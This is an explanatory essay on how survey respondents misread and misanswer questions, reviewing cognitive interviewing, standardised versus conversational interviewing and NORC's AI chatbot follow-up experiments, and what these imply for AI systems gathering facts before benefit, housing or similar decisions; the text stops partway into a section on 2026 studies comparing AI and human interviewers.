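# Asking people the right questions before an AI makes a consequential decision about them

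## How people answer questions, and why a decision depends on it

Governments, employers, landlords and health services increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide who gets a benefit, a job, a home or medical care. Such decisions are consequential, meaning they seriously affect a person's income, housing, health, work, liberty or legal status. Often only the person affected knows the facts that should settle the decision, so someone or something has to ask. But people misread questions, forget facts and guess when they answer. Survey researchers have been studying how this happens since the 1980s.

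Interviewers for the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official US unemployment rate, ask people whether they had more than one job last week, counting part-time, evening and weekend work. Conrad and Schober (2000), in *Clarifying Question Meaning in a Household Telephone Survey*, imagine putting this question to someone who babysits for several families. She could reasonably and honestly say yes, but the survey's record would then be wrong. Under the rules in the U.S. Census Bureau's *Current Population Survey Interviewing Manual* (2015), a person who does the same type of work for several employers has only one job if that is common in the occupation, and babysitters are among the listed examples.

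In a survey, misclassifying one babysitter barely changes a national estimate. But suppose a benefits office asks her the same question and treats a second job as a sign of undeclared income. She answers "yes" because she thinks the question is about how many families pay her. The file now shows several jobs, and the office decides to cut her payment. The outcome would have been different if the office had known that all her earnings come from one line of work, which she has already declared. This is a piece of context, meaning a fact about her situation that bears on the decision and that the decision-maker does not yet have. An AI system that reads only the file cannot get that fact from the word "yes", however well it reasons.

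### Four steps from question to answer

The psychologist Roger Tourangeau divided answering a question into four steps in a 1984 review, one of three papers in Tourangeau, Bradburn and colleagues' *Background Papers*. A respondent has to understand the question, recall the relevant facts, make a judgment about them if the question calls for one, and choose a response. Errors can occur at any step.

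Suppose a benefits form includes the question "On how many days in the past two weeks did you do paid work?" The claimant is a cleaner who picks up shifts as they come, and the correct answer is four.

She may go wrong at comprehension. The office means the fourteen days up to today, a Wednesday. She takes "the past two weeks" to mean this calendar week and the one before it, so she leaves out a shift from twelve days ago and writes three. Tourangeau described the same two readings for a question about visits to the doctor. He also cited a study in which some people misreported whether their birthday fell within the last six months, probably because they could not turn the phrase into a date. Printing the starting date on the form removes most of this trouble at no cost.

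Retrieval can fail even when she has the right fortnight in mind. Two of the shifts were in the same building with the same tasks, and she remembers them as one. Similar events become hard to tell apart in memory, which Tourangeau counted among the major sources of forgetting.

At the judgment step, she remembers every shift but cannot date the one when she slipped on a wet floor and hurt her wrist. It was three weeks ago. People tend to remember emotionally striking events as more recent than they were, so she counts that shift and writes five.

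Or she gets all of that right, and the error happens when she enters her response. The box accepts only a number, so she enters 4, where she would have told a person "four, but that job has finished". The office then treats four days a fortnight as her normal pattern. Respondents also deliberately edit their answers at this stage, leaving things out to avoid embarrassment or adding things so as not to disappoint the interviewer.

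The steps do not always run in this order. Some people pick an answer before the interviewer has finished reading the question, and others refuse to answer rather than search their memory. Tourangeau himself later reviewed the research in *The survey response process from a cognitive viewpoint* (2018) and found the model still productive, but said it neglects motivation and the social side of an interview. These omissions matter here because someone asking for housing or asylum has motives and fears that a survey volunteer lacks.

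### Misunderstanding, and answering without trying

A comprehension failure occurs when a respondent takes a question to mean something other than its author intended. The cause can be an unfamiliar term, or a plainly worded question that has two sensible readings. Survey methodologist Gordon Willis gives an example of the second in *Cognitive Interviewing* (1999). When asked how long a person had used a cane or wheelchair, some people counted from the first use ("since 1960, so about 30 years"), while others added up only the periods of actual use, which came to ten years. Willis had to ask the survey's sponsor which figure it wanted.

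The babysitter has a different difficulty, a mapping problem. She knows what "job" means, and what she cannot tell is how the word applies to an unusual arrangement like hers. Conrad and Schober, in *Conversational Interviewing and Data Quality*, use the example of a lamp. A survey asks whether you bought household furniture last year. If you bought a chair you say yes without a thought. If you bought a lamp, the right answer depends on a definition that you have never seen. (For that survey, lamps are not furniture.)

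The Census Bureau defines "work" and "job" in ways that few people would apply to their own lives without help. Fred, a character in its manual, was paid to build a deck for a friend last week but does not usually build decks. Under the bureau's definitions, he worked but does not have a job. One hour of paid activity in the week counts as work, and the payment can be meals or lodging. A nurse whom an agency calls in at short notice, with no definite schedule, also does not have a job.

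People can also make the opposite mapping mistake to the babysitter's and leave out work that the survey wants to count. In *Probing for Informal Work Activity*, Abraham and Amaya (2018) added probes, which are follow-up questions that ask for more detail, relevance or confirmation. Their results suggest that probing could improve the official estimates of employment and of multiple jobholding. A detailed probe and a simpler, catch-all one did not work equally well, and a follow-up question helps only if it reminds people of the work they left out.

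Respondents often do not know that they need help. The babysitter in the example hesitates and asks, which gives the interviewer a chance to clarify, but another babysitter would confidently say "yes". Conrad and Schober point out that some people who do notice their uncertainty keep quiet, because admitting confusion about an everyday word is embarrassing or because working out what to ask takes effort.

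The effort of answering also leads people to satisfice, which means giving an answer that is merely good enough. They may search their memory only partway, or skip the search and take the first option that looks reasonable, say "don't know", or give the same rating to every item in a list. They can do this even when the question is clear to them. Long forms make satisficing more likely, and so probably do forms that people fill in when ill, tired or worried.

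Acquiescence is the tendency to answer "yes" or "agree" whatever the question says. *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions* also includes answering "true", and reports that the tendency can distort both the estimated share of people who hold a belief and the correlations between beliefs. It can be a form of satisficing, since agreeing is easy, but politeness and deference also produce it, and some groups are more prone to it than others. This makes questions that already contain their answer risky when a decision depends on them. Some people who do have other income will say yes to "You have no other income, is that right?" Asking "What other money came in last month?" avoids this problem because it can't be answered with a yes.

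These failures look identical in a file. The same "yes" could come from a babysitter with a mapping problem, someone rushing to finish the form or someone who agrees with officials on principle. The remedies differ. Better wording helps with a comprehension failure, and a mapping problem calls for an explanation that fits the particular person, but neither does much for a respondent who has stopped trying.

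### Testing a question before it counts

Survey organisations look for these problems with cognitive interviewing. Alcser and Conrad (2007), in *Cognitive Interviews*, describe it as a way of pretesting a questionnaire in which people think aloud while they answer draft questions and the interviewer's probes about their thinking. It mostly exposes comprehension problems, and sometimes problems in how people build an answer or pick an option. The Cognitive Interview used by police forces is a different technique, meant to help witnesses remember more of an event.

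In the pure think-aloud version, the tester reads the question, then says little beyond "tell me what you're thinking". Most people need practice first, and Willis suggests having them count the windows in their home and describe what they see as they count. In one of his sample transcripts, the tester asks a man how many times he has talked to a doctor in the last twelve months. The man has a neighbour who is a doctor, has taken his children to a paediatrician, and has seen a chiropractor. He cannot give a number because he does not know which of these conversations the question is about, and an answer of "3" on a form would not have shown that confusion.

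Many people are poor at thinking aloud and just answer the question, so testers have come to rely more on probes. A tester might ask what "outpatient" means to the person, how they would put the question in their own words, or how sure they are of their answer. Scripted probes are written in advance for every tester to use. Spontaneous probes occur to the tester during the conversation, often after a hesitation. Willis thinks the most productive probes tend to be spontaneous, but he recommends using both kinds. A probe must not lead the person. "Did you think the question was asking just about physicians?" suggests an answer, so the tester should name all the reasonable possibilities instead.

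Experts review the draft questions, then testers interview five to ten people, write up their notes question by question, meet, and reword the questions. As few as four interviews can be enough for a round if they reveal a serious fault early. There are usually up to three or four rounds. Recruiters look for people whose circumstances are likely to expose problems with the question. For example, Schwartz, Lynn and Gortman, in *What's Work?*, tested questions about work on people with non-standard workplaces, unusual hours or more than one job.

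One of Willis's worked examples resembles a question a benefits office might ask. The draft read "Has anyone in the household ever received vocational rehabilitation services from", followed by two options, the state programme and any other such programme. Testers asked people to repeat the question in their own words, to say what a "vocational rehabilitation program" was, and to say how sure they were that the family member had received the service. People struggled with the question's length and technical language, and some took the term to cover any kind of physical therapy, so a household could have answered yes because someone had a few sessions for a bad back.

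The testers split the question into parts. The new version asks first whether anyone has ever received "job rehabilitation services", then who, and then whether the state or another programme provided them. This is easier to follow, but someone whose physical therapist treated an injured shoulder so that she could return to warehouse work may not know whether that counts as job rehabilitation. The rewording fixed the comprehension failure but left her with a mapping problem, and another round of testing might well have produced a third wording that troubled somebody else.

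Some questions cannot be fixed and have to be dropped. When testers asked people for the main reason they had not tested their homes for radon, a radioactive gas, many had never thought about it. Instead of saying so, they gave reasons that sounded defensible, and the sponsor agreed to drop the question. Designers of an AI interviewer that asks claimants why they missed a deadline or left a job should probably keep this in mind.

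Willis argues that testing a question on nine or ten volunteers can reveal real faults, though it does not estimate how common they are. If a question fails for one person with a particular illness, nobody needs to find fifty more such people to prove the fault is real. A large trial run is not always better at reaching the relevant people. In one pretest of 300 households, fewer than twelve people got as far as an important section on canes, wheelchairs and similar devices, whereas laboratory testers had recruited users of such devices on purpose. Some field evidence also supports the findings of small tests. In laboratory interviews about physical effort at work, office workers who did little or no heavy work often claimed to do between one and four hours of it a day, apparently because "none" sounded feeble. Willis and a colleague predicted that asking first whether people did any physical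 activity at all would lower the reported amounts. Three field studies, the largest with almost 1,000 respondents, confirmed the prediction.

All this is good reason to trust the problems that testers find, but weaker reason to think they have found them all. Volunteers tend to have more education than the people who will face the real form, so a test that finds no problems proves little. Thinking aloud also makes people think harder than usual, so the method is poorly suited to detecting satisficing. Testers also disagree about such things as whether a person is confused or just pausing for breath, and Willis concedes that the results rest on "clinical judgment". He wants several testers on each round to get a variety of opinions. The University of Michigan's guidelines for cross-cultural surveys, *Cognitive Interviewing*, add that a change that solves a problem in one setting can cause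 trouble in another.

The most important limitation for consequential decisions is that the person in the test has nothing at stake. Willis warns against using the laboratory to judge whether people will answer honestly about drug use or sexual behaviour, because on those topics the setting can matter more than the wording. A paid one-hour session does not reproduce the situation of a claimant who expects to lose her rent money over a wrong answer.

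### The same words or the same meaning

Even a well-tested question will reach people its testers did not foresee. Most official bodies use a structured form, a set of questions that is the same for everyone and usually has fixed answer options. When an interviewer reads out the questions, the organisation has to decide how the interviewer should respond if someone asks what a word means.

In standardised interviewing, every respondent hears the same words and the interviewer does not explain them. If a babysitter asks whether her work counts as one job or several, the interviewer repeats the question or says it means whatever she takes it to mean. The aim is to keep interviewers from influencing answers, and supporters of the method judge its success by how little results vary between interviewers. In conversational interviewing, the interviewer reads the question as written and may then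 explain what it means, in whatever words help. The test of this method is whether the answers fit the survey designers' definitions.

Conrad and Schober recorded two interviews with the same woman. In the first, which was standardised, she said five people lived in her home, then mentioned a sister at college who came back for the summer. The interviewer asked how many *she* would say lived there, and she stayed with five. In the second, a different interviewer explained that people away at school do not count, and she changed her answer to four. Many benefits depend on household size, so a difference of one person can change how much money a household receives.

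Critics of conversational interviewing reasonably worry that an interviewer who is free to explain may also lead or mislead respondents. Conrad and Schober reply that handing the question back, though supposedly neutral, can also mislead, because it implies that the respondent's own reading is the intended one, when usually it is not. Reading the full definition to everyone would treat people equally, but the definitions are long, averaging 47 words for the employment survey and 103 for a housing survey in one set of their studies. Testing questions cannot remove the need for explanation, because no single wording can show everyone how it applies to their own life. In Conrad and Schober's experiments, explanations made answers about unusual situations more accurate but also made interviews longer.

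Practice has not consistently followed either theory. One set of training materials told Current Population Survey interviewers to repeat a misunderstood question word for word and then use only neutral probes, while another told them to clear up misunderstandings before moving on.

When answers are used to make a decision, there is a fairness argument both for asking everyone the same words and for adapting the words so that everyone understands the question the same way. Fixed wording gives all applicants the same test, and a tribunal can later see exactly what each of them was asked. But applicants in the same circumstances are meant to end up with the same facts on file, which is presumably what the rule-makers wanted, and that requires them to understand the question the same way. Forms used to have the advantage of being cheaper than trained interviewers. An AI that can talk with every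 applicant weakens that advantage, but the worry that adapting a question may lead people towards an answer remains.

Conversational interviewing also requires settled definitions of the key concepts. In Conrad and Schober's studies, government agencies had already published these definitions, so the interviewers had something correct to explain. If an agency has never decided whether a sister who is a student belongs to the household, an AI that explains the question to her family is making up the rule.

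## A telephone survey in which interviewers could explain the questions

Survey researchers can rarely tell whether an answer is right. If a woman says over the telephone that she has one job, the interviewer has nothing to check it against. Frederick Conrad, then at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, and Michael Schober of the New School for Social Research avoided this problem by asking people about somebody else's life. They wanted to know how much more accurate conversational interviewing is than standardised interviewing, and how much longer it takes.

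### Invented people with known answers

*How Interviewers’ Conversational Flexibility Affects the Accuracy of Survey Data* describes the first experiment, which Conrad and Schober ran in 1996 and published in full a year later. Paid volunteers sat in a government laboratory in Washington with floor plans, work descriptions and purchase receipts for fictional people. Census Bureau interviewers telephoned them and asked twelve questions about jobs, housing and purchases, taken from three government surveys. The interviewers never saw the documents, so they could not steer anyone towards an answer they knew to be right. The researchers knew the right answers because the agencies' official definitions determined them in every case.

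The papers for each question came in an easy version and a hard version, which had a mapping problem. For example, respondents had to say whether Kelly had bought household furniture. In the easy version, they held a receipt for an end table. In the hard version, the receipt was identical except that it was for a floor lamp, which the definition excludes. In another situation, Pat babysat for one family all week in the easy version and for several families in the hard one. Each respondent got six easy situations and six hard ones.

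In the easy situations, almost every answer was correct with either method. In the hard ones, respondents were right 27% of the time in standardised interviews and 87% of the time in conversational ones. The 27% score suggests that people were not guessing, since guesses on a yes-or-no question would be right about half the time, though some of the questions asked for a number. Respondents probably applied the everyday meaning of the words with some confidence, and the researchers had picked situations where that meaning was likely to mislead them.

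The conversational interviews were more accurate but took much longer. In *Misunderstanding Standardized Language in Research Interviews*, Schober, Conrad and Fricker (2004) report median lengths of 3.4 minutes for the standardised interviews and 11.5 minutes for the conversational ones, the longest of which took 35 minutes. Much of the extra time did not improve accuracy. On the easy situations, the conversational interviews used more than four times as many words as the standardised ones, although people were getting those answers right anyway.

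The researchers designed half of the situations to be hard. In real life, hard situations might be so rare that explaining the questions would waste nearly everyone's time.

### The same ten questions, a week apart

For the national study they published in 2000, interviewers from the research firm Westat telephoned a random sample of US households and interviewed 227 people twice, about a week apart. The first interview was standardised for everyone. In the second, a different interviewer asked the same ten questions, and people were randomly assigned to either another standardised interview (118 people) or a conversational one (109 people). Five questions were about housing, such as the number of bedrooms, and five were about purchases, including furniture, moving expenses and liquor. The agencies responsible for the questions had already tested all ten.

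Respondents were now describing their own lives, so Conrad and Schober could not check the answers directly and relied on two indirect measures. The first was the share of answers that changed between the two interviews. When both interviews were standardised, 11.0% changed, which is normal when government surveys ask people a second time, since people forget things and make slips. When the second interview was conversational, 21.8% changed.

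To check whether the changed answers were more accurate, the researchers asked everyone who said yes to a purchase question to list what they had bought, then compared the lists with the official definitions. In the first interviews, 57% of the listed purchases fitted the definitions. In the second interviews, the figure was again 57% for standardised interviews but 95% for conversational ones. People who switched to "no" in a conversational interview were mostly right to do so, because only 21% of the purchases they dropped had fitted the definition. Among people who switched to "no" in a second standardised interview, 52% of the dropped purchases had fitted, so the change was about as likely to be a mistake as a correction.

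The lists leave out people who wrongly said no both times, because they never listed anything. A benefits claimant would make this kind of error if she said she had no childcare costs because she did not realise that paying her neighbour counts.

Better wording could have prevented some of the misunderstandings. Of the 139 about moving expenses, 130 came from people counting either the petrol, food and lodging for their own journey or the hire of a truck for a move they did themselves, when the question covered only the fees of professional movers. A few added words would probably have fixed both problems. But people misunderstood 15 of the 17 parts of the definition for home repairs, and 23 of 26 for furniture. A question worded to prevent all of these mistakes would be too long to follow.

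The two interviews with the woman whose sister was at college show how easily an unusual fact can go unmentioned. In the first call, she brought up her sister unprompted. Her sister's being away at college determined the correct answer under the official definition, but the interviewer could not explain the rule and recorded five people. A week later she answered five again, without hesitating or mentioning her sister. The second interviewer still listed the people the survey leaves out, such as overnight guests and anyone living away for work, military service or school, and the woman corrected her answer to four.

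Both interviewers had asked essentially the same question, and her household had not changed. She understood "live in your home" to include someone who is away for most of the year. The first interviewer recorded the wrong number and the second recorded the right one, though no decision depended on either. An interviewer who explained only on request would have recorded five both times, because she did not raise the matter again on the second call.

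### Six requests in 165 questions

Interviewers began each conversational interview by warning respondents that official definitions might differ from everyday ones and encouraging them to ask questions if they had any doubt. In the 17 interviews that Conrad and Schober transcribed, respondents asked for an explanation on six of the 165 questions.

The interviewers explained something on 143 questions, nearly always without being asked. Sometimes they were responding to a hint from the respondent. When one interviewer asked about expenses for repairs inside the home, the respondent mentioned some plumbing work instead of answering yes or no. The interviewer explained that only work done by somebody else counted. After a little confusion, it turned out that the household had done the plumbing itself, so the answer was no. More often there was no hint, and on 73 questions the interviewer gave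 part of the definition before the respondent had spoken.

There were only six requests partly because nobody needs to ask about a point the interviewer has just explained, as happened with those 73 questions. But even if all six requests fell among the other 92 questions, people asked about fewer than 7% of them. In these 17 interviews, 35 answers differed from the first interview, and the interviewer had stepped in before every change. Going by the standardised group, nine or ten answers would have changed anyway. The other 25 or so changes seem to be partly due to an explanation, and at most six of them can have followed a request. The sample is small, but the gap is wide, and an offer to explain on request would have missed most of the misunderstandings.

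Some people don't ask what a question means because they are embarrassed or because asking takes effort. According to Conrad and Schober in *Promoting Uniform Question Understanding in Today’s and Tomorrow’s Surveys*, many others do not realise there is a problem.

Conrad and Schober also tried to make asking easier. In another laboratory study, respondents read the questions about the invented people on a screen and could click on a highlighted term to see its definition, so they did not have to admit confusion to anyone or work out what to ask. People who had been told only that definitions were available clicked for 23% of questions. Those who had also been told that they would sometimes need a definition to answer correctly clicked for 81%. The pattern was the same in easy and hard situations, and Conrad and Schober concluded that people in the second group were clicking on almost everything,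 whether or not they felt unsure. The instruction had made looking up definitions a routine, which is useful because people's own sense of doubt is a poor guide to when they need one.

Conrad (2006) thinks it unlikely that people feel as embarrassed asking a computer what a word means as they do asking an interviewer, though he notes evidence that computers can also make people self-conscious. In the web experiments in *Bringing features of human dialogue to web surveys*, answers were particularly accurate when the system could offer definitions unprompted as well as supply them on request. The same presumably holds for an AI system that asks follow-up questions, so ending each message with an invitation to ask if anything is unclear would be a weak safeguard.

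### Partial help

Some organisations compromise by letting interviewers explain a question only if someone asks, or read out a definition but not rephrase it. *When and How Should Survey Interviewers Clarify Question Meaning?* (Schober, Conrad and Fricker, 1999) reports a test of such compromises, using the same laboratory, questions and invented people as the first experiment. One group of interviewers could read out the official definition, but only when a respondent explicitly asked. Another group could use their own words, also only on request. The third group could help whenever they thought it necessary but had to read from the script.

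The researchers let interviewers explain a question only when respondents explicitly asked for help. Interviewers explained the rule for counting jobs if a respondent asked, "Does babysitting for two families count as one job or two?", but had to withhold it if the respondent only said, "Well, I babysit for two families."

All three compromises produced more accurate answers than strictly standardised interviews but less accurate ones than full conversational interviews. Their median lengths, 7.4 to 7.8 minutes, also fell in between. Across the five methods, each additional minute was associated with about seven percentage points more accuracy in the hard situations. Conrad (2001) reports that, where help was available, people answered correctly in 61.7% of the hard situations and asked for an explanation in only 47.0% of them. But they had some sense of when they needed help, since they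 asked about three times as often in hard situations as in easy ones.

Reading definitions from a script can confuse respondents. When one respondent asked what "part-time" meant, the interviewer read out a long definition of a job, with clauses about anticipated profits and irregular schedules, and the respondent then had to ask what the question had been. In 46 of the hard cases where interviewers gave an explanation, they read or described only parts of the definition that were irrelevant to the situation. Respondents answered correctly in 33% of those cases, only slightly more often than the 27% with no explanation. Accuracy was highest when interviewers could decide when to explain and use their own words, as in the full conversational method. Schober and colleagues found that either freedom alone helped much less.

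Interviewers need some skill to judge when to explain a question. Hubbard, Conrad and Antoun (2020), in *The Benefits of Conversational Interviewing Are Independent of Who Asks the Questions*, repeated the comparison with 490 people in a national survey about the US economy. Again more answers changed when the second round of questions was conversational (18.3%) than when it was standardised (13.1%). Interviewers also took a test of how well they read emotion and intention from a tone of voice. Those with low scores often recited a definition as soon as they had read the question. When they did this, 24% of answers changed, compared with 35% when they waited for some sign of trouble. High scorers almost never explained in advance. As many answers changed in their interviews as in the low scorers' interviews, and they finished sooner.

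The signs can be as slight as a pause or an "um". Conrad, in *Conversational Interviewing*, summarises a 2012 experiment in which answers containing either were less reliable than fluent ones, both on the telephone and face to face. Waiting for such a sign would still have failed in the case of the sister at college, because the respondent gave the second "five" fluently. For a term that many people misunderstand, giving everyone the definition is probably worth the few seconds it takes.

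### The objection from standardised interviewing

Floyd Fowler and Thomas Mangione, whose 1990 book *Standardized Survey Interviewing* sets out the strict method, worried that interviewers who were free to explain questions would bias the answers, each in a different way. *Quantitative conversations* also cites their practical argument that standardising shortens interviews and cuts the cost of training and coding.

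The evidence on wrong explanations is fairly reassuring. In the transcripts from the national study, the conversational interviewers gave definitions correctly on 116 of 121 occasions, or about 95%, and each of the five interviewers made one mistake. The rate was the same in the laboratory studies, over 432 occasions. Even a wrong explanation sometimes helped. One interviewer told a respondent, incorrectly, that only money counted as pay. The respondent then said that Chris got no pay cheque but had her tuition fees reduced in return for her work, and the interviewer realised that this counted as pay.

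Interviewers can pressure respondents even when they use an accurate definition. For their 2004 paper, Schober and colleagues asked eleven Census Bureau interviewers to work as they usually did. One of them asked whether anyone in a household had a business. The respondent said that Harry had done some gardening on the side since he retired. The interviewer asked whether Harry had a telephone listing, then suggested that the gardening was "technically" not really a business. The respondent agreed but insisted that it was work. The listing was relevant to the official definition, but the interviewer drew the conclusion. A respondent inclined to agree might have accepted the opposite conclusion just as readily.

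The behaviour of the same eleven interviewers suggests that standardised interviewing is not uniform in practice. One never broke the strict rules, while three broke them on at least a third of the questions. Respondents answered correctly in 36% of the hard situations overall, and in 79% of those where the interviewer broke the rules. The more experienced interviewers got less accurate answers in hard situations, possibly because they kept to the rules more closely, although with only eleven interviewers this may be chance.

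Fowler and Mangione also feared that interviewers would differ from one another, and testing this required a larger study. If answers collected by the same interviewer resemble each other even slightly, a survey of 1,800 people provides less information than 1,800 independent answers would. According to the project's grant summary on Grantome, government agencies in particular had hesitated to use conversational interviewing, partly for this reason and partly because it takes longer.

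West, Conrad and colleagues (2018) compared conversational and standardised interviewing in Germany in *Can conversational interviewing improve survey response quality without increasing interviewer effects?* West (2019) describes the design in *Designing Studies for Comparing Interviewer Variance Components*. Sixty interviewers worked face to face in 15 areas. In each area, two had trained in conversational interviewing and two in standardised interviewing. The researchers drew the sample from a government database of employment histories, choosing people who were in work but had been unemployed at least once. They randomly assigned 120 people to each interviewer so that the groups would differ only by chance. The questions covered housing, past employment and social networks, and the researchers could check many of the answers against the official records.

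For each question, a statistical model separated the variation between interviewers from the remaining variation between respondents, with separate estimates for the two methods. Five of the 55 items showed significantly more variation between interviewers under the conversational method, though two or three would be expected to cross the usual 5% threshold by chance. Where variation did increase, the researchers compared it with the gain in accuracy by using the mean squared error, which is the square of the average error plus the variance. The conversational method still had the lower mean squared error, because it reduced the average error enough to outweigh the added variance.

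This answers the objection well for surveys, but it is less reassuring for a decision about one person. The items that West singles out include weekly working hours and the longest period of employment in the past twenty years, both of which a benefits office might well ask about. He found that conversational interviewers added substantial error of their own to the employment item, and he wonders whether some of them applied the method unevenly. West, Conrad and colleagues (2017), in *Nonresponse and measurement error variance among interviewers in standardized and conversational interviewing*, found that under both methods, differences in how accurately interviewers measured things tended to matter more than differences in whom they recruited. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in a national average, but a claimant meets only one interviewer, so nothing offsets that interviewer's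 error. Using one AI to interview everyone would remove the differences between interviewers, but a mistake in how it explained a rule could affect every claimant.

Some of the explaining is wasted. Mittereder, Durow and colleagues (2018), in *Interviewer-respondent interactions in conversational and standardized interviewing*, coded 111 of the German recordings and found that conversational interviewers seemed to explain things even when respondents showed no sign of confusion. In the US national study, 76% of the interviewers' interventions did not change the answer. That study's conversational interviews took a median of nine minutes, compared with five for the standardised ones. Four extra minutes are a serious drawback for a survey that calls thousands of people to estimate a price index, but a trivial one for a decision about somebody's rent.

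### What changes when the answer matters

Conrad and Schober confine their claims to factual questions on non-sensitive topics, which excludes drug use and sexual partners. They would not assume that an interviewer can explain an opinion question without influencing the reply. Hubbard and colleagues found that explanations changed answers to opinion questions too, from 19.7% in the standardised interviews to 27.8% in the conversational ones. But no official record exists of what a person thinks, so it is hard to tell whether an explanation cleared up the question or shifted the opinion. Many consequential decisions depend on answers to questions of this kind, such as how afraid an asylum seeker is of going home or how much pain a worker can bear.

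The respondents were also unusually easy to interview. Those in the laboratory had answered a newspaper advertisement and averaged almost 16 years of education. Those in the national study had agreed to two recorded calls and already completed one. The interviewers needed only about an hour to learn the definitions for ten or twelve questions, which did not change while they worked. The rules for a disability benefit are far longer, and officials and tribunals often disagree about what they mean.

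Above all, nobody in these experiments had a reason to prefer one answer to another. The woman with the sister at college gained nothing by saying four instead of five. If her housing support rose with household size, an interviewer who first explained that students living away do not count would be showing her which fact to leave out. The explanation would still help an honest claimant, though it might tempt a desperate one to hide that fact. It would probably be safer to ask who sleeps in the home during term and who during the holidays, record the answer, and apply the definition afterwards. The first interviewer had already heard everything needed to do this but could record only a number.

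## AI follow-up questions compared with fixed questionnaires

A chatbot can ask thousands of people follow-up questions at once. In *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (2025), Barari, Angbazo and colleagues at NORC, a survey research organisation at the University of Chicago, compared this with a fixed questionnaire. About 1,800 American adults from an online panel completed their survey in a chat window in July 2024.

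The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three versions. The first asked fixed questions and never followed up. In the second, an AI told respondents how it had interpreted their answers and asked whether that was correct. In the third, the AI asked for more detail, or for a clearer answer if the original answer seemed off topic.

All three versions asked people about the most important problem facing the country, the state of the economy, their main source of news and their occupation. People who got the AI answered in their own words. People who got the fixed version wrote freely about the country's problems and the reasons for their view of the economy, but picked from a list for everything else.

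### Sorting answers during the conversation

Before researchers can count open answers, they have to code them, or sort them into categories. An answer saying that groceries have become unaffordable might go under "cost of living". Coders normally do this after the survey has closed, when it is too late to ask what an unclear answer meant. In live coding, the AI picks a category while the respondent is still there. The NORC researchers gave the AI the names of the categories, such as 23 official occupational groups, but no examples of answers that belonged in them.

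The AI used three kinds of probe. In a confirmation probe, it told respondents which category it had chosen for their answer and asked, "Is that correct?" Those who said no, or whose answers the AI had failed to categorise, then had to choose the right category from a list. In an elaboration probe, the AI asked for more detail. When one person gave their occupation as "Contractor", it asked what type of contracting work they did. The AI used a relevance probe when an answer missed the question. When another person answered the occupation question with "per week 35 hours", it explained that it had asked about the type of work and tried again. It could ask only one such follow-up per question, so it could not clarify a second unclear answer.

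### Agreeing with a wrong reading

Barari and colleagues measured the accuracy of the AI's live coding in two ways. They first counted a category as correct if the respondent agreed with it. By that measure, the AI correctly coded 66% of news sources, 74% of answers about the country's problems, 81% of reasons for people's views on the economy, 85% of occupations, and 96% of answers on whether the economy was doing well or badly. They also had three human coders sort a sample of 100 answers to each question, and counted the majority's choice as correct. By that measure, the AI's accuracy ranged from 71% for news sources to 91% for whether the economy was doing well or badly. News sources were probably hard to code because people use different names and abbreviations for the same outlet.

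Both sets of figures include answers where the AI missed a category. The two measures differ much more on the categories the AI did propose.

| Question | Respondents accepted the AI's category | Human coders agreed with it |
|---|---|---|
| Most important problem | 96% | 80% |
| Economy good or bad | 96% | 91% |
| Reasons for view of economy | 96% | 67% |
| Main news source | 93% | 61% |
| Occupation | 92% | 78% |

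The researchers attribute the gap to acquiescence. The design also gave people a practical reason to say yes, because saying no brought up a long list of categories to read. The AI's mistakes were often small, since people who rejected a category tended to choose a similar one, such as inflation instead of jobs. A roughly correct category is easy to accept, especially on a phone, which most respondents used.

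Some of the people who accepted the AI's suggestion may have been right, because they knew what they had meant and the coders had only their words. Someone who wrote "prices", for example, may have been thinking of petrol. The coders found that between 10% and 40% of answers fitted none of the categories, while fewer than 5% of respondents chose "none of the above". But most respondents never saw that option, because they had already accepted the AI's suggestion. The experiment did not show anyone a deliberately wrong category, which would have measured acquiescence more directly.

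If the coders were always right, a third of the categories the AI proposed for people's economic reasons were wrong. Respondents rejected only 4% of all the proposed categories, so asking "Is that correct?" would have caught at most about one in nine of the mistakes.

The chatbot ran on a version of GPT-3, a long-superseded model that OpenAI released in 2020. A current model would probably make far fewer coding mistakes, so these accuracy figures are a poor guide to AI today. But the tendency to agree comes from the respondents, so a better model does not remove it. If the remaining mistakes are more plausible, people may be even less likely to object to them.

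This is a problem for an AI that checks its understanding by asking "is that right?" before a consequential decision. A claimant might explain that she left her job because her manager moved her to night shifts and she had nobody to look after her children. If the AI summarises this as leaving for family reasons and asks whether that is right, she may say yes because it is close enough. The file then leaves out the change of shifts, which may entitle her to a payment. It also records that she confirmed the summary, and an official or tribunal would probably give a confirmed summary more weight than an unchecked one.

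Barari and colleagues suggest replacing the yes-or-no question with a list in which the AI's category is the suggested choice. That might help, but a suggested choice is also easy to accept. Keeping the claimant's own words in the file beside the summary, and asking an open question about whatever the decision depends on, would probably be safer. "What would have let you stay in the job?" gives her a reason to mention the night shifts again. Wrong summaries may also do more lasting harm, since in experiments on eyewitness memory, chatbots have led people to remember things that did not happen.

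### More detail, at some cost

People who got elaboration or relevance probes gave more specific answers about the country's problems and the economy, and explained their views more often. The coders, who did not know which version each person had taken, found no improvement in how complete, relevant or understandable the answers were, but nearly all the answers were relevant to begin with. The extra text mostly used the same vocabulary as other respondents' answers, which suggests that people said more about the same points and did not raise many new ones. The researchers could not compare answers about news sources and occupations because the fixed version had used lists for those questions.

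The AI followed up on at least 96% of the answers to each question. The researchers conclude that it could generally identify when an answer needed elaboration, but following up nearly every time doesn't really show that it could tell which answers needed it.

The fixed version took an average of 3.1 minutes, the confirmation version 4.1 and the elaboration version 5.9. Dropouts numbered 43, 64 and 88, or about 7%, 10% and 13% of those who started. Among those who finished, people who got elaboration probes found the survey slightly less easy, less satisfying and more frustrating, by less than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Confirmation probes made no detectable difference to the ratings. The ratings exclude everyone who dropped out, so they probably make the chatbot look better than it was. Dropping out would matter more in a benefit claim than in a survey, because someone who gives up halfway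 may lose the benefit.

### Newer models and human interviewers

Two experiments from 2026 compared AI interviewers with human ones. *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also included a fixed questionnaire on the same topics, so it shows more directly what follow-up questions add. The researchers asked homeowners about buying windows and doors. An AI based on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 interviewed 139 people aloud, and another 154 recorded spoken answers to fixed questions on the same platform. Professional human interviewers used the same topic guide to interview 24 separately recruited people.

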